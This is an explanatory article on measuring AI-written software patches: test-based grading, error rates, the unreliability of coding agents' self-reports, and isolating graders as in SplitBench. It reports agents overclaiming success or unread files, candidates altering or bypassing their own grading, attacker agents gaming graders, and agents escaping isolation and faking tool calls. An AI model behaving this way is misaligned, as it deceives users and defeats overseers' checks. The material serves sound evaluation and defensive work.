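# Evaluating AI-written software solutions on several measures with an external evaluator

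## What is evaluated, and what the evaluator returns

An AI system that writes software usually works on an existing program. Someone gives it the program's files and a request in ordinary language, and it returns a patch, which is a set of edits to those files. Evaluating the patch means finding out whether the edits do what the person asked, what else they changed, and what resources the changed program needs to run. The evaluator consists of the people, programs and machines that take these measurements and issue a verdict. Each solution submitted to the evaluator is called a candidate. An AI system may submit one candidate or several hundred for the same request, usually with a self-report, which is its own account of the work (for example, "all tests pass").

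### One small bug

Suppose a payment app contains this function, which divides a bill among diners, in cents:

```python
def split_bill(total, people):
    share = total // people
    return [share] * people
```

The operator `//` divides and discards the remainder, so splitting a bill of 1,000 cents among three people gives shares of 333 cents, and the total is one cent short. A user reports the problem and asks that the shares add up to the bill, with nobody paying over a cent more than anybody else. The app's developers fix the function by handing out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first diner. Their change is the reference patch, which is the project developers' own solution to the task. They also add the first of the two tests below. The second already existed.

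```python
assert split_bill(1000, 3) == [334, 333, 333]
assert split_bill(900, 3) == [300, 300, 300]
```

A test passes if it runs to the end without an error and fails otherwise, so a crash counts the same as a wrong answer. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) uses exec(s, R) for the result, pass or fail, of running test s on program R, and R ∘ X for the program after applying patch X. If X is the reference patch, a fail-to-pass test, such as the 1,000-cent test, is one for which exec(s, R) = fail and exec(s, R ∘ X) = pass. A pass-to-pass test, such as the 900-cent test, passes on both versions and checks behavior that the change should not alter.

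These labels apply to a test only in relation to a particular pair of program versions. *StatePortal* (2026) points out that assigning them requires running the test on both versions, because reading the patch is not enough. If the developers had given the odd cent to the last diner, the same 1,000-cent test would have failed both before and after their fix, and it would be useless for grading solutions.

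The evaluator now receives three candidate patches. The lump-sum patch gives all the leftover cents to the first diner. The extra-cent patch always adds one cent to the first diner's share, even when no cents are left over. The last-diners patch distributes the leftover cents as the developers did, but starts with the last diner.

| Version | 1,000 among 3 (tested) | 900 among 3 (tested) | 1,100 among 3 (untested) | Verdict | Meets the request? |
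|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 333, 333, 333 | 300, 300, 300 | 366, 366, 366 | fail | no |
| Reference patch | 334, 333, 333 | 300, 300, 300 | 367, 367, 366 | pass | yes |
| Lump-sum patch | 334, 333, 333 | 300, 300, 300 | 368, 366, 366 | pass | no |
| Extra-cent patch | 334, 333, 333 | 301, 300, 300 | 367, 366, 366 | fail | no |
| Last-diners patch | 333, 333, 334 | 300, 300, 300 | 366, 367, 367 | fail | yes |

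The extra-cent patch makes the fail-to-pass test pass, but it overcharges the first diner on a bill that used to divide evenly. This is a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change no longer works after it. The pass-to-pass test detects the regression, but the evaluator misjudges the other two candidates.

### Where the pass/fail rule comes from

The verdicts in the table follow a rule that comes from the benchmark *SWE-bench* and that most evaluations of AI-written patches now use. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark's 2,294 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. They looked for pull requests (changes that a developer submits to a project for review) that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that edited test files. They used the edits to the test files as the tests and the remaining edits as the reference patch. They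 ran the tests before and after applying the reference patch, and kept a task only if at least one test went from fail to pass.

To grade a candidate, the evaluator repeats the second of those runs with the candidate in place of the reference patch. The task counts as solved only if all fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass. A missing test counts as a failure, and a patch that does not apply scores zero. Tests that failed after the developers' own change do not affect the grade.

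Later task sets use the same rule. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) applies it to 500 tasks that software developers had screened, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* applies it to larger changes in other projects. However, audits in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* found many faulty tasks in both sets.

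SWE-bench gives the AI system the issue and the program but withholds the tests. Strictly, a test is withheld only if the AI system sees neither its content nor its result while producing its candidate. Suppose the AI system that wrote the last-diners patch learns only that a hidden test failed, and may try again. It can move the odd cent from one diner to the next until the test passes, without ever reading the test. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes a hidden test as visible to the search if its verdicts guide the choice of candidate.

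### Why passing is weaker than being correct

A patch is correct if the changed program does what was requested on every valid input. Tests check only a sample of those inputs. With bills of up to 100,000 cents and parties of up to ten, the function has a million possible inputs, and the two tests cover two of them. The lump-sum patch passes both tests, even though it breaks the one-cent limit on a third of all bills for three people and on eight in ten bills for ten people. When an evaluator passes a wrong candidate like this, the error is called a false acceptance.

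A patch can pass a genuine fail-to-pass test and still be incomplete. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) observes that such a test may cover only one manifestation of the bug and so steer the repair towards a partial patch. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) describes a case from the web framework Django in which a newly generated test failed on the original program and passed on an AI system's patch. The test had checked only one part of the required behaviour, and the patch failed the task's official tests.

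With the last-diners patch, the evaluator makes the opposite error, a false rejection, which means failing a correct candidate. The patch does everything the user requested, but it fails because the test checks a detail the user never mentioned (who pays the odd cent). OpenAI gives a real example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reported that a function ignored one of its arguments, but the test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers had chosen in a later discussion, which the AI system had no access to.

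A false rejection of this sort comes from the test oracle, which is whatever supplies a test's expected result. In the bill example, the oracle is the list written into the assertion. Wu and colleagues also describe using a reference program run on the same inputs, or a human reviewer's judgment. Another option is to check the request directly, by testing that the shares sum to the total and differ by at most a cent. For the 1,100-cent bill, that check would correctly fail the lump-sum patch and pass the last-diners patch.

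Adding more tests of the old kind can help with only one of the errors, false acceptances. Wu and colleagues note that if the candidates and their results stay fixed and every test must pass, a longer list of tests can only keep or shrink the set of accepted candidates. More tests therefore can't get a correct patch accepted if an existing test rejects it, and each new assertion adds another chance of a wrong or overly specific expected result.

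### What the verdict is for

Which error matters more depends on how the verdict will be used, so the evaluator should state what decision the verdict will inform before measuring anything. It also helps to state the errors as rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) defines the false-acceptance rate as the probability that a wrong answer passes, and the false-rejection rate as the probability that a correct answer fails. These rates are written as f and g below, with invented figures to show the arithmetic.

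One use of the evaluator's scores is to compare AI systems. If a system solves a share p of the tasks, its expected score is f + (1 − f − g)p, where f is the share of wrong solutions accepted and g is the share of correct solutions rejected. Gupta and Joshi give the same relation for rewards. When f and g are the same for every system and sum to less than one, the expected scores are closer together than the true solve rates but keep their order. The order can change when the error rates differ between systems. If f is 10% and g is 5%, a system that solves half the tasks has an expected score of 52.5%. A rival that solves only 40%, with the same g but an f of 30%, scores 56% and ranks higher. Sparse tests make this more likely, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a ranking that had partly measured which wrong programs happened to fit the tests. False rejection rates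 can differ too, because a system that saw the developers' fix in training can reproduce a required detail that a system working from the request has no reason to guess.

When an evaluator is used to choose among several candidates for one task, false acceptance is a worse error than false rejection. Suppose a fifth of a system's attempts are correct, with f and g as before. Of 100 attempts, 19 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass, so about 30% of the accepted candidates are wrong. Making more attempts would not change that proportion. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) identifies this limit in systems that sample until a candidate passes, where false acceptances cap accuracy whatever the computing budget. If f were zero, the first candidate to pass would be correct, even if the evaluator had already rejected many correct ones. A false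 rejection means the system has to make another attempt, unless it discards the only correct candidate that the budget allowed.

The same evaluator is often used for training, as *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes. In reinforcement learning, the system makes many attempts, the evaluator gives each a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The dangerous error is a false acceptance that the system can learn to produce. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group, so once every attempt earns full reward by the same trick, the rewards no longer differ and learning stalls. In arithmetic tasks with planted evaluation errors, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that consistent false rejections mostly delayed learning, whereas consistent false acceptances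 could stall it or destroy the system's ability to do the task. It is less certain whether false acceptances are worse in themselves, and the experiments in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) do not settle this. Gupta and Joshi put more weight on whether the system can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

The last decision is whether to merge the patch, making it part of the program people use. A false acceptance exposes every customer to a fault, while a false rejection usually leads to a second look or a rewrite, though it can also leave a serious bug in place for longer. For a payment app, a false acceptance is clearly worse. The decision to merge also depends on more than passing tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainers of three projects could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other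 code, or having poor code quality, and behavioural tests are of little use for judging code quality.

### What "external" can mean

The evaluator must be external to the AI system whose work it judges. Outsiders may write the tests, run them, decide the verdict or report it, and an evaluation may use outsiders for only some of these steps. A company that runs SWE-bench on its own model and publishes the score relies on other people's tests but does the rest itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs other people's tests on its own infrastructure, as its *SWE-bench Verified* explains. METR, which evaluates AI systems, divided the work further. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs and the tests from the benchmark, maintainers gave the merge verdicts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each patch, and METR reported the result.

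Wu and colleagues rightly advise against using the single label "independent" for all this. A test may stay secret throughout and still come from the same AI model that wrote the patch, so both may rest on the same misreading of the request. A hidden test written by the project's developers may have been in the model's training data.

### What to measure, and in what order

A full evaluation takes five measurements of each candidate:

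- whether it does what the request asks, which the fail-to-pass tests sample;
- what it breaks, which the pass-to-pass tests sample;
- how it behaves on changed inputs, such as a bill of 1,100 cents;
- how much time, memory and other resources it uses;
- whether the verdict repeats, since a flaky test can both pass and fail on unchanged code.

The evaluator reports these results side by side, without merging them, as the candidate's result profile. For the lump-sum patch, which received a bare verdict of "pass", the profile might show both original tests passing, wrong answers on one in three new bills for three people, no change in run time, and the same results on every repetition.

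The work goes in this order:

1. Freeze the candidate. Record the exact edits and the version of the program they apply to, so that nobody can alter either once measuring has begun.
2. Run it apart from its author, where neither the AI system nor the candidate's code can reach the withheld tests or the program that computes the verdict.
3. Measure, and keep the result of each test separately. A timeout or a broken machine is a different event from a wrong answer.
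4. Check the evaluator on patches whose standing people already know. At the very least the original program should fail and the reference patch should pass.
5. Combine the measurements, if the decision calls for a single score or choice. Some of them may act as gates, requirements that a candidate must meet before any other measurement counts: a faster way of splitting the bill is worth nothing if the shares do not add up.
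6. Report the profile along with the verdict, who did which part of the work, and the cases that remain uncertain.

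## Why the AI system's own report is not a measurement

An AI system usually submits its patch with a self-report covering much of what the evaluator wants to know. The system may claim that the tests pass, that nothing else changed and that the program runs faster than before. These claims can't replace measurements in the result profile, even though copying them would save most of the work of an evaluation, because a measurement has to depend on the candidate. The extra-cent patch fails the 900-cent test whatever its author believes, but a self-report can be the same whether or not the patch works.

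### How often self-reports are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own. They drew 500 sessions at random, took one complete report from each session that had one, and excluded reports that were out of scope or unclear, which left 435. One author compared each report with the conversation and commands that preceded it, and another checked the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the log contained evidence against it or if it went further than the log could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100.

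A long report contains many claims, any of which may be unfaithful, so the rate per claim is lower than the rate per report. The accuracy figures that Yang and colleagues give for their detector (described below) imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. Missing evidence lowers this estimate, because they could not label a claim unfaithful when they had nothing to check it against. The sessions also come from public projects whose developers chose to have their work logged, so the rate inside companies may differ.

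A separate set of 339 claims, each challenged by a user and then conceded by the AI system, indicates what the false and unsupported claims were about. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, 13.3% misdescribed something the system had observed, such as a count or the outcome of a check, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work to the wrong source, component or version. (A few claims fall into two categories.) The set includes only errors that users noticed, and they probably notice a fix that doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation of one that does, so the share of overstated success may be somewhat too high.

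In one of these sessions, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The AI system added calls to a routine that sets up the tables, and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program query them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The system reread the routine only after the user objected, and found that it discarded every database command it was meant to run, because each block of commands began with a comment. A reviewer comparing the report with the patch would have found every edit in place, but it took a run of the program to show that the edits had no effect.

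Some of an AI system's claims about its work can't be checked from session logs. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by setting tasks where the log would show whether the system had done what it reported. They asked twelve AI models to review collections of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded which file contents reached each model. A file counted as read if the model saw even one line that occurred nowhere else in the collection. Even by this lenient standard, the models left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

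An incomplete review is not a misreport if the system discloses it. In its final response, the system disclosed the gap in 19.6% of incomplete runs, claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and did not mention the gap in 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together, they made up 59% to 96% of incomplete runs, depending on the model. The false claims mattered because those runs missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files: 58.2%, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file.

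The percentages do not apply to everyday programming. Reviewing files is a different job from writing a patch, there were only five scenarios, and the researchers made them large and tangled partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the study does establish that current systems will report work they have not done, even when the task is feasible, their tools work, and nobody has told them to hide anything.

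### Admissions and claims of success

When an AI system's report on its own work is false, it is more likely to be a claim of success than an admission of failure. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new AI agents from a written requirement or improve existing ones. They compared each coding agent's final report with the commands it had run, the files it had delivered and the feedback it had received while working. They counted a report as unsupported only if it conflicted with those records, so a failure in later testing was not enough. Of 61 final reports, 40 claimed completion and 21 admitted partial completion or failure. Nine reports were unsupported, and all nine claimed completion.

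If accuracy were unrelated to whether a report claimed completion, all nine inaccurate reports would fall among the 40 that claimed it by chance about one time in sixty. The sample is small, however, and finding no errors in the 21 reports that admitted incomplete work is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13% for such reports.

In four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents, the system vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In another case, it described improvements from a round of work that was missing from the delivery, and the frozen file was identical to the one it had started with. An evaluator that freezes the candidate first can catch missing work like this by comparing the files.

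*CodeActionBench* (2026) shows the same imbalance in three AI systems that wrote code to control a robot and had to judge for themselves whether they had completed the task. The systems correctly reported between 88% and 98% of their successes, but only 70.0%, 36.8% and 29.3% of their failures. In the other failed attempts, they claimed success or stopped without making a claim.

An AI system's report of a failure is good evidence that something is missing, but its report of success is weak evidence that the solution is complete. This is partly because "everything works" is false if even one requested behaviour is missing, whereas "the export still fails" needs only one failure to be true.

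An evaluator can use this difference to save effort by sending a candidate back when the system itself names an unmet requirement. It should still measure some of those candidates, because a system sometimes reports failure on an attempt that succeeded. *CodeActionBench* calls this an underclaim, and automatic rejection would turn every underclaim into a false rejection. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that graders may rate a candid report below one that claims completeness, so that training discourages disclosure over time. They did not test this, but an evaluator that penalises every admission and accepts every claim would create that incentive. Candour does not make the work better either. In their study, the runs that disclosed unread files missed 76.8% of the planted defects, more than any other group.

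### What a claim of success is worth

In this invented example, an AI system produces 100 candidates, of which 60 are correct. It claims success for all 60 and for 20 of the other 40, and reports failure for the remaining 20. This means 75% of its claims of success (60 of 80) are true.

Somebody who has watched this system for a while might conclude that its claims are 75% reliable and plan accordingly. But the figure belongs to the system and the tasks together. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and c the share of wrong candidates for which the system claims success. If it claims success for every correct candidate, the proportion of claims that are true is

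p / (p + c(1 − p)).

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, this gives 0.6 / 0.8, or 75%. Suppose the tasks are harder and only 20 of 100 candidates are correct. The system claims success for those 20 and, as before, for half of the 80 wrong ones, so only 20 of its 60 claims, or a third, are right. To know how likely a claim is to be right, the evaluator would need to know p, which is what the evaluation is meant to find.

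We can also treat the self-report as an evaluator and describe it with the error rates from the previous section. It accepts half of all wrong candidates (f = 50%) and rejects no correct ones (g = 0), so the measured solve rate is 80% when the true rate is 60%. The invented evaluator with f = 10% and g = 5% would accept 57 of the 60 correct candidates and 4 of the 40 wrong ones. The measured solve rate would then be 61%, and 93% of the accepted candidates would be correct.

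### Choosing by the system's own score

An AI system can also attach a number to each candidate, such as its estimate of the probability that the patch is correct. This seems convenient when there are many candidates, because the evaluator can simply pick the one with the highest number.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models estimate the chance that their own patches will succeed, using 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. After a model wrote a patch, a separate agent running the same model judged it. This agent could read the changed program but had no access to the test results. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73% chance of success on average, and 35% succeeded. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

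Overconfidence alone would not ruin a ranking, since the best patch would still come first if every estimate were 40 points too high. Choosing the best patch depends on whether correct patches get higher estimates than wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn correct patch gets a higher estimate than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The three models scored 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, and with only 100 tasks, none of these is clearly better than chance.

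Choosing the candidate with the highest self-assigned score can also favor the one the system overrates most. If two candidates are equally good, their scores can differ only because the system overrated one more than the other, and that one is chosen. If they differ in quality, the scores may also carry real information, and the outcome depends on how many candidates there are.

To see this, return to the system with 60 correct candidates in every 100, and suppose it scores them as follows:

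| Candidates | Number in 100 | Self-assigned score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 90% |
| Wrong, and the system noticed | 20 | 40% |
| Wrong, and the system noticed nothing | 18 | 90% |
| Wrong, and the system misread the request so thoroughly that it saw nothing to doubt | 2 | 99% |

A random pick is correct 60% of the time. If the system keeps producing candidates in these proportions and the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of five, breaking ties at random, the pick is correct 70% of the time. This falls to 63% with ten candidates and 28% with fifty, because a larger pool is more likely to contain one of the candidates with an overstated score of 99%. The scores help filter out candidates with faults the system detected, but picking the highest score from a large pool tends to select an overstated one.

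Results from small pools agree with the favourable part of this example. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), AI systems made eight attempts at each engineering task. Choosing the attempt that the system forecast would do best recovered 41% of the gain a perfect chooser would have made over a random pick. Choosing by the score on development tests recovered 50%. The forecasts were therefore informative, unlike most of the estimates Kaddour and colleagues collected. One likely reason is that the systems in OWE-Bench had development scores to go by, in which case some of the forecasts' value came from measurements.

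An evaluator could recalibrate the system's stated confidence by replacing each stated value with the success rate observed at that value. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence was higher than actual success, and recommends using it only for ranking unless it is recalibrated. Kaddour and colleagues removed nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's miscalibration with this method. But this method leaves the candidates in the same order, so it can't improve a poor ranking. It also requires cases in which someone has already measured whether the patch was correct.

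### Error, inference and deception

These arguments hold even if the AI system never lies. Some false statements come from misreading or miscounting. In one SWE-chat session, the system added four items to a six-item to-do list and reported a total of fourteen.

Other statements are unsupported inferences, in which the system uses a true observation to conclude something nobody checked. One system tested a rebuilt plug-in with a stand-in for the program that would load it. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, and the system reported that it should start normally. When the user tried the plug-in in the real program, it hung.

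A system would be deceiving deliberately if it stated something it believed to be false in order to mislead the reader. Comparing its report with a log cannot establish this, because the log records what the system did but not what it intended. Smyth and colleagues accordingly define overclaiming without reference to intent, and Yang and colleagues test only whether a claim has support. Even without deception, the self-report is not a measurement, because it can contain honest errors and unsupported inferences. The possibility of deliberate deception matters more for deciding how strictly to limit the system's access to the grader.

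An AI system's report can be truthful and still leave open whether its solution works. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a page of general rules with each task and checked the results with hidden tests. One rule was to add a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and another was to do exactly what the task specified. On these tasks, the two rules conflicted. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, added the safeguard. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, while fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests had passed, but tests that a system writes for itself are based on its own interpretation of the task.

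Dhuri worked alone, the hidden tests follow his reading of the conflicting rules, and the 11 steps come from only four small programs. One could argue that Codex CLI had followed its instructions, but someone who read only its report would not have known that this was in question.

### What self-reports are good for

The evaluator should still collect self-reports, because doing so takes almost no effort and each specific claim is something to check. If the system reports that the missing tables now exist, the evaluator can start the program and query them. Yang and colleagues propose that a report should include the version it concerns, the conditions under which the system checked it, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. Under this proposal, the system would report that the plug-in started in 19 milliseconds with the stand-in and that nobody had yet tried the plug-in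 in the real program.

AI systems disclose more when questioned than in their routine reports. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 4,799 questions about the state of the work on 37 coding tasks, such as failed attempts, workarounds and unresolved risks. Readers who had only the reports recovered 52.0% of the answers, and readers with the full record recovered 92.7%. The AI systems answered 93.6% correctly when asked. The gap persisted on bugs that the systems had verifiably fixed, so omissions do not indicate that the work failed. An evaluator can therefore ask which approaches failed and which checks the system skipped, and use the answers to decide what to test first.

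An evaluator can also check claims about past actions, such as "I ran the full test suite", against the log, but only if the system cannot tamper with the log. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from that incident showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

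Checking every claim against a long log is slow for a person, so Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to automate it. The detector gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the log up to that point and guidance based on the types of error they had found. The model picks out the claims that can be checked and labels each as faithful or unfaithful, with the evidence. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, the detector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. The same model reached 80.42% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

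Macro-F1 is the plain average of two F1 scores, one for unfaithful claims and one for faithful claims. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), so it is low if either one is low. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that really were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that were flagged. FaithDetector had a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%, which gives an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Averaging by class keeps the more common class from dominating the score. Because about 79% of the claims were faithful, a detector that never flagged anything would be right that often, but its macro-F1 would be only 44%.

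At these rates, FaithDetector misses about one unfaithful claim in eight, and about one alarm in eleven is false. Yang and colleagues tested it against their own labels, which they acknowledge may share errors with the detector. They also warn that a system trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it, and that rewarding only the absence of false claims would encourage systems to leave things out. Most importantly, FaithDetector checks the report against the log, and a wrong patch can come with a faithful report. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the report's accuracy separately from the task's success.

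An AI judge that reads the system's self-report while deciding whether the task succeeded mixes that report into its measurement. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service tasks in which a system might say it had issued a refund when the database contained none. He gave five AI judges transcripts of such failures mixed with real successes, and tried several kinds of instructions. No combination of judge and instructions reached an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge also received the full task specification. Transcripts with confident wording, such as "successfully updated", got markedly higher completion scores whether or not the action had happened.

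AI judges of code have the same weakness. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested judges that are now more than a year old, and found that a comment declaring the code correct could lead a judge to pass code that was wrong. Hiding the self-report from the judge is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't solve the problem. When Advani removed the closing message, and then everything the system had written, the judges still did no better than 0.65. On a second set of tasks, where the systems wrote no closing message, the judges appeared to take a long series of actions as a sign of success. Advani's own labels for which systems had succeeded came from checks on the final state of the database.

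## Keeping the evaluator apart from the code it judges

Checking what a program does is safer than trusting its author's account, but it usually means running the program. To test a candidate for `split_bill`, an ordinary test program loads the candidate's code, calls the function, compares the answer with the expected list and records a pass or a failure. The candidate's code runs in the same environment as the test program, so it can affect the files, tools and results there. Candidates have altered or bypassed their own grading, both in deliberate tests of benchmarks and in ordinary evaluations.

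The evaluator has to run the code as well as read it, as the routine that failed to create the missing database tables showed. But it can arrange the work so that a candidate cannot pass just by controlling the machine it runs on. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SplitBench. It assumes that the candidate's code controls everything in its environment and that the AI system knows how the grading works. Only the hidden test data, such as the expected answers, and a random seed for generating test inputs have to stay secret.

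### Running in one place and judging in another

SplitBench first freezes the candidate. After the AI system's workspace has shut down, SplitBench compares the files in the directories meant for the work with the originals. It lists every changed file with a digest of its contents, a short code that would change if anybody edited the file. The candidate excludes programs that were still running in the workspace, tools installed elsewhere and edits to the test files. For the payment app, the candidate would be the new version of the file containing `split_bill`.

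SplitBench then copies the candidate onto a clean copy of the original program in a new environment, so nothing else the AI system did to its own machine, deliberately or by accident, can affect the tests.

The tests run in the new environment, while the expected answers stay outside it with a trusted grader, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle. The grader sends only the inputs, such as a bill of 1,000 cents and three people. A small program called an adapter passes them to `split_bill` and returns the output, perhaps 334, 333 and 333, without checking it. The grader then compares the output with the expected answers and produces the verdict.

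This protects the verdict even if the candidate takes over the adapter. A false message that all tests passed would have no effect, because the grader checks only the shares. To pass, the candidate would have to return the right shares for an input it first receives during the evaluation.

The candidate's output could still harm the grader, for instance by using up its memory. SplitBench therefore accepts only one value of limited size from the adapter, in a format fixed in advance, and gives the grader its own time and memory limits. A crash, timeout or malformed answer in the candidate's environment counts as a failure, because the candidate could have caused it. This means a correct candidate can be rejected if it times out on a busy machine. A fault in the evaluator's own equipment leaves the attempt without a verdict.

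SplitBench also stores the values the candidate returned. The comparison is deterministic, so anyone with the expected answers can recompute a disputed verdict without rerunning the candidate.

SplitBench runs each case in a new environment and destroys that environment afterwards. A case is one test or a group of tests run together. If the 1,000-cent and 900-cent tests were separate cases, a file left behind by one could not change the result of the other. This also helps honest candidates, because tests can interfere with each other by accident.

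Lastly, SplitBench runs candidates in environments without network access, so they can't fetch an answer or send out the test inputs. While the AI system is working, it can reach its underlying model and whatever sites the task allows. A relay forwards its requests to the model and holds the access key. By default, the relay blocks the model provider's own web search, which runs on the provider's machines and would otherwise bypass these restrictions.

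The design depends on the barriers between environments. SplitBench uses Docker containers, which isolate programs from each other but share the core of the host machine's operating system. Houlamy and colleagues assume the containers will keep programs isolated, although they acknowledge that AI systems have escaped from containers before. An operator could use virtual machines instead, which are more strongly isolated, without changing the rest of the design.

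### What SplitBench achieved

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and DeepSWE v1.1 (long engineering tasks in software projects). One AI agent rewrote each task's grading but kept its tests, and another looked for faults until it had no more objections. The team converted 180 of the 202 tasks at a median cost of about $10 per task and about $3,000 in total at public prices. These figures exclude the cost of the coordinating agents and later revisions. The reviewing agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, so skipping the review to save money would probably produce a faulty grader.

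Fourteen tasks did not fit the design. Five needed special privileges or access to system directories, three required a running process such as a server, two required results in places SplitBench could not capture, and four set a speed target. SplitBench can't judge speed because the candidate controls everything in the environment where it runs, including any clock. The other eight tasks could not be converted for more practical reasons, such as their size or because the benchmark's own solution failed its tests.

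The converted tasks gave nearly the same verdicts as the originals. Two AI systems attempted the tasks, and Houlamy and colleagues ran both the original grader and SplitBench's grader on the same files wherever they could. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%). In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the AI system had changed or added test files, which the original grader used and SplitBench ignored. In the last, the solution's result depended on timing and could vary between runs.

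The 98.7% agreement rate excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of an error in two conversions. Counting all seven as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%. Agreement is also a limited standard, because both graders use the same tests and can accept the same wrong patch.

The conversions have a larger gap in their regression tests. A DeepSWE task can have thousands of regression tests, and rewriting them all would have taken a lot of work, so in 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions SplitBench accepts the original test program's report of pass or failure, which the candidate could falsify. SplitBench still compares actual values for the requested feature, so a false report alone can't pass the task. But in a result profile, the measure of what the patch breaks would be less secure than the measure of what it fixes.

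Houlamy and colleagues also tested whether candidates could cheat. During the conversions, their agents wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weak evidence, however, because the study admitted only conversions that rejected every attack written for them.

A later, more informative campaign used an AI attacker that made 360 attempts to pass tasks without solving them. The attacker could read the grading code in half the attempts, but never the hidden data. The attacking model's safeguards stopped 53 attempts. SplitBench rejected 243 of the remaining 307 and passed 64. Of these wrong passes, 47 came from weak tests in the original tasks, 12 relied on answers that were already public, and two came from conversion errors. In the last three, the candidate returned acceptable values without containing the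 code the task asked for. The grader could not detect this because it has no access to how a value was computed.

No attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself. But Houlamy and colleagues told the attacker not to break out of its container or attack the network components, so the campaign did not test those barriers.

### Three grading arrangements

Most evaluations of AI-written code use one of three arrangements, which differ in where the tests run and where the verdict comes from.

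| Arrangement | Example | What the candidate can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run in the AI system's own environment | Terminal-Bench 2.0's original grader | The tests, their tools and their report, along with anything left over from the work |
| Tests run in a fresh environment, which also produces the verdict | SWE-bench's standard grader | The environment in which the tests run and their report |
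| Tests run in a fresh environment, and a grader elsewhere decides the verdict | SplitBench | The values it returns, which the grader checks |

Grading in the AI system's own environment is the simplest arrangement, and it can handle a task whose result is a running server, because the server is still running when grading begins. It is reasonable for a developer's quick check during a project, when a person will look at the patch anyway. But it leaves too much under the AI system's control for a score that somebody will publish or use as a reward.

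A fresh environment removes what the candidate left behind, but the candidate's code still runs beside the tests. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who moved the tests to a clean container and repeatedly strengthened them. The strongest attacker that could read the grading code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts on Terminal-Bench tasks. The corresponding figure for SplitBench was 25%, but the attackers and tasks differed, and most of SplitBench's wrong passes came from weak tests.

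There are also intermediate arrangements. Harbor, the framework that both converted benchmarks use, recently added a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted user account inside the grading container. The expected answers remain in that container, protected by file permissions, so they are safe only while those permissions hold. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to rebuild published biology software, and kept the test data and scoring logic in a separate group of containers from the one where the agents worked. This keeps the test data from an agent while it works, but whether it also keeps the data from the agent's finished code depends on where that code runs during scoring.

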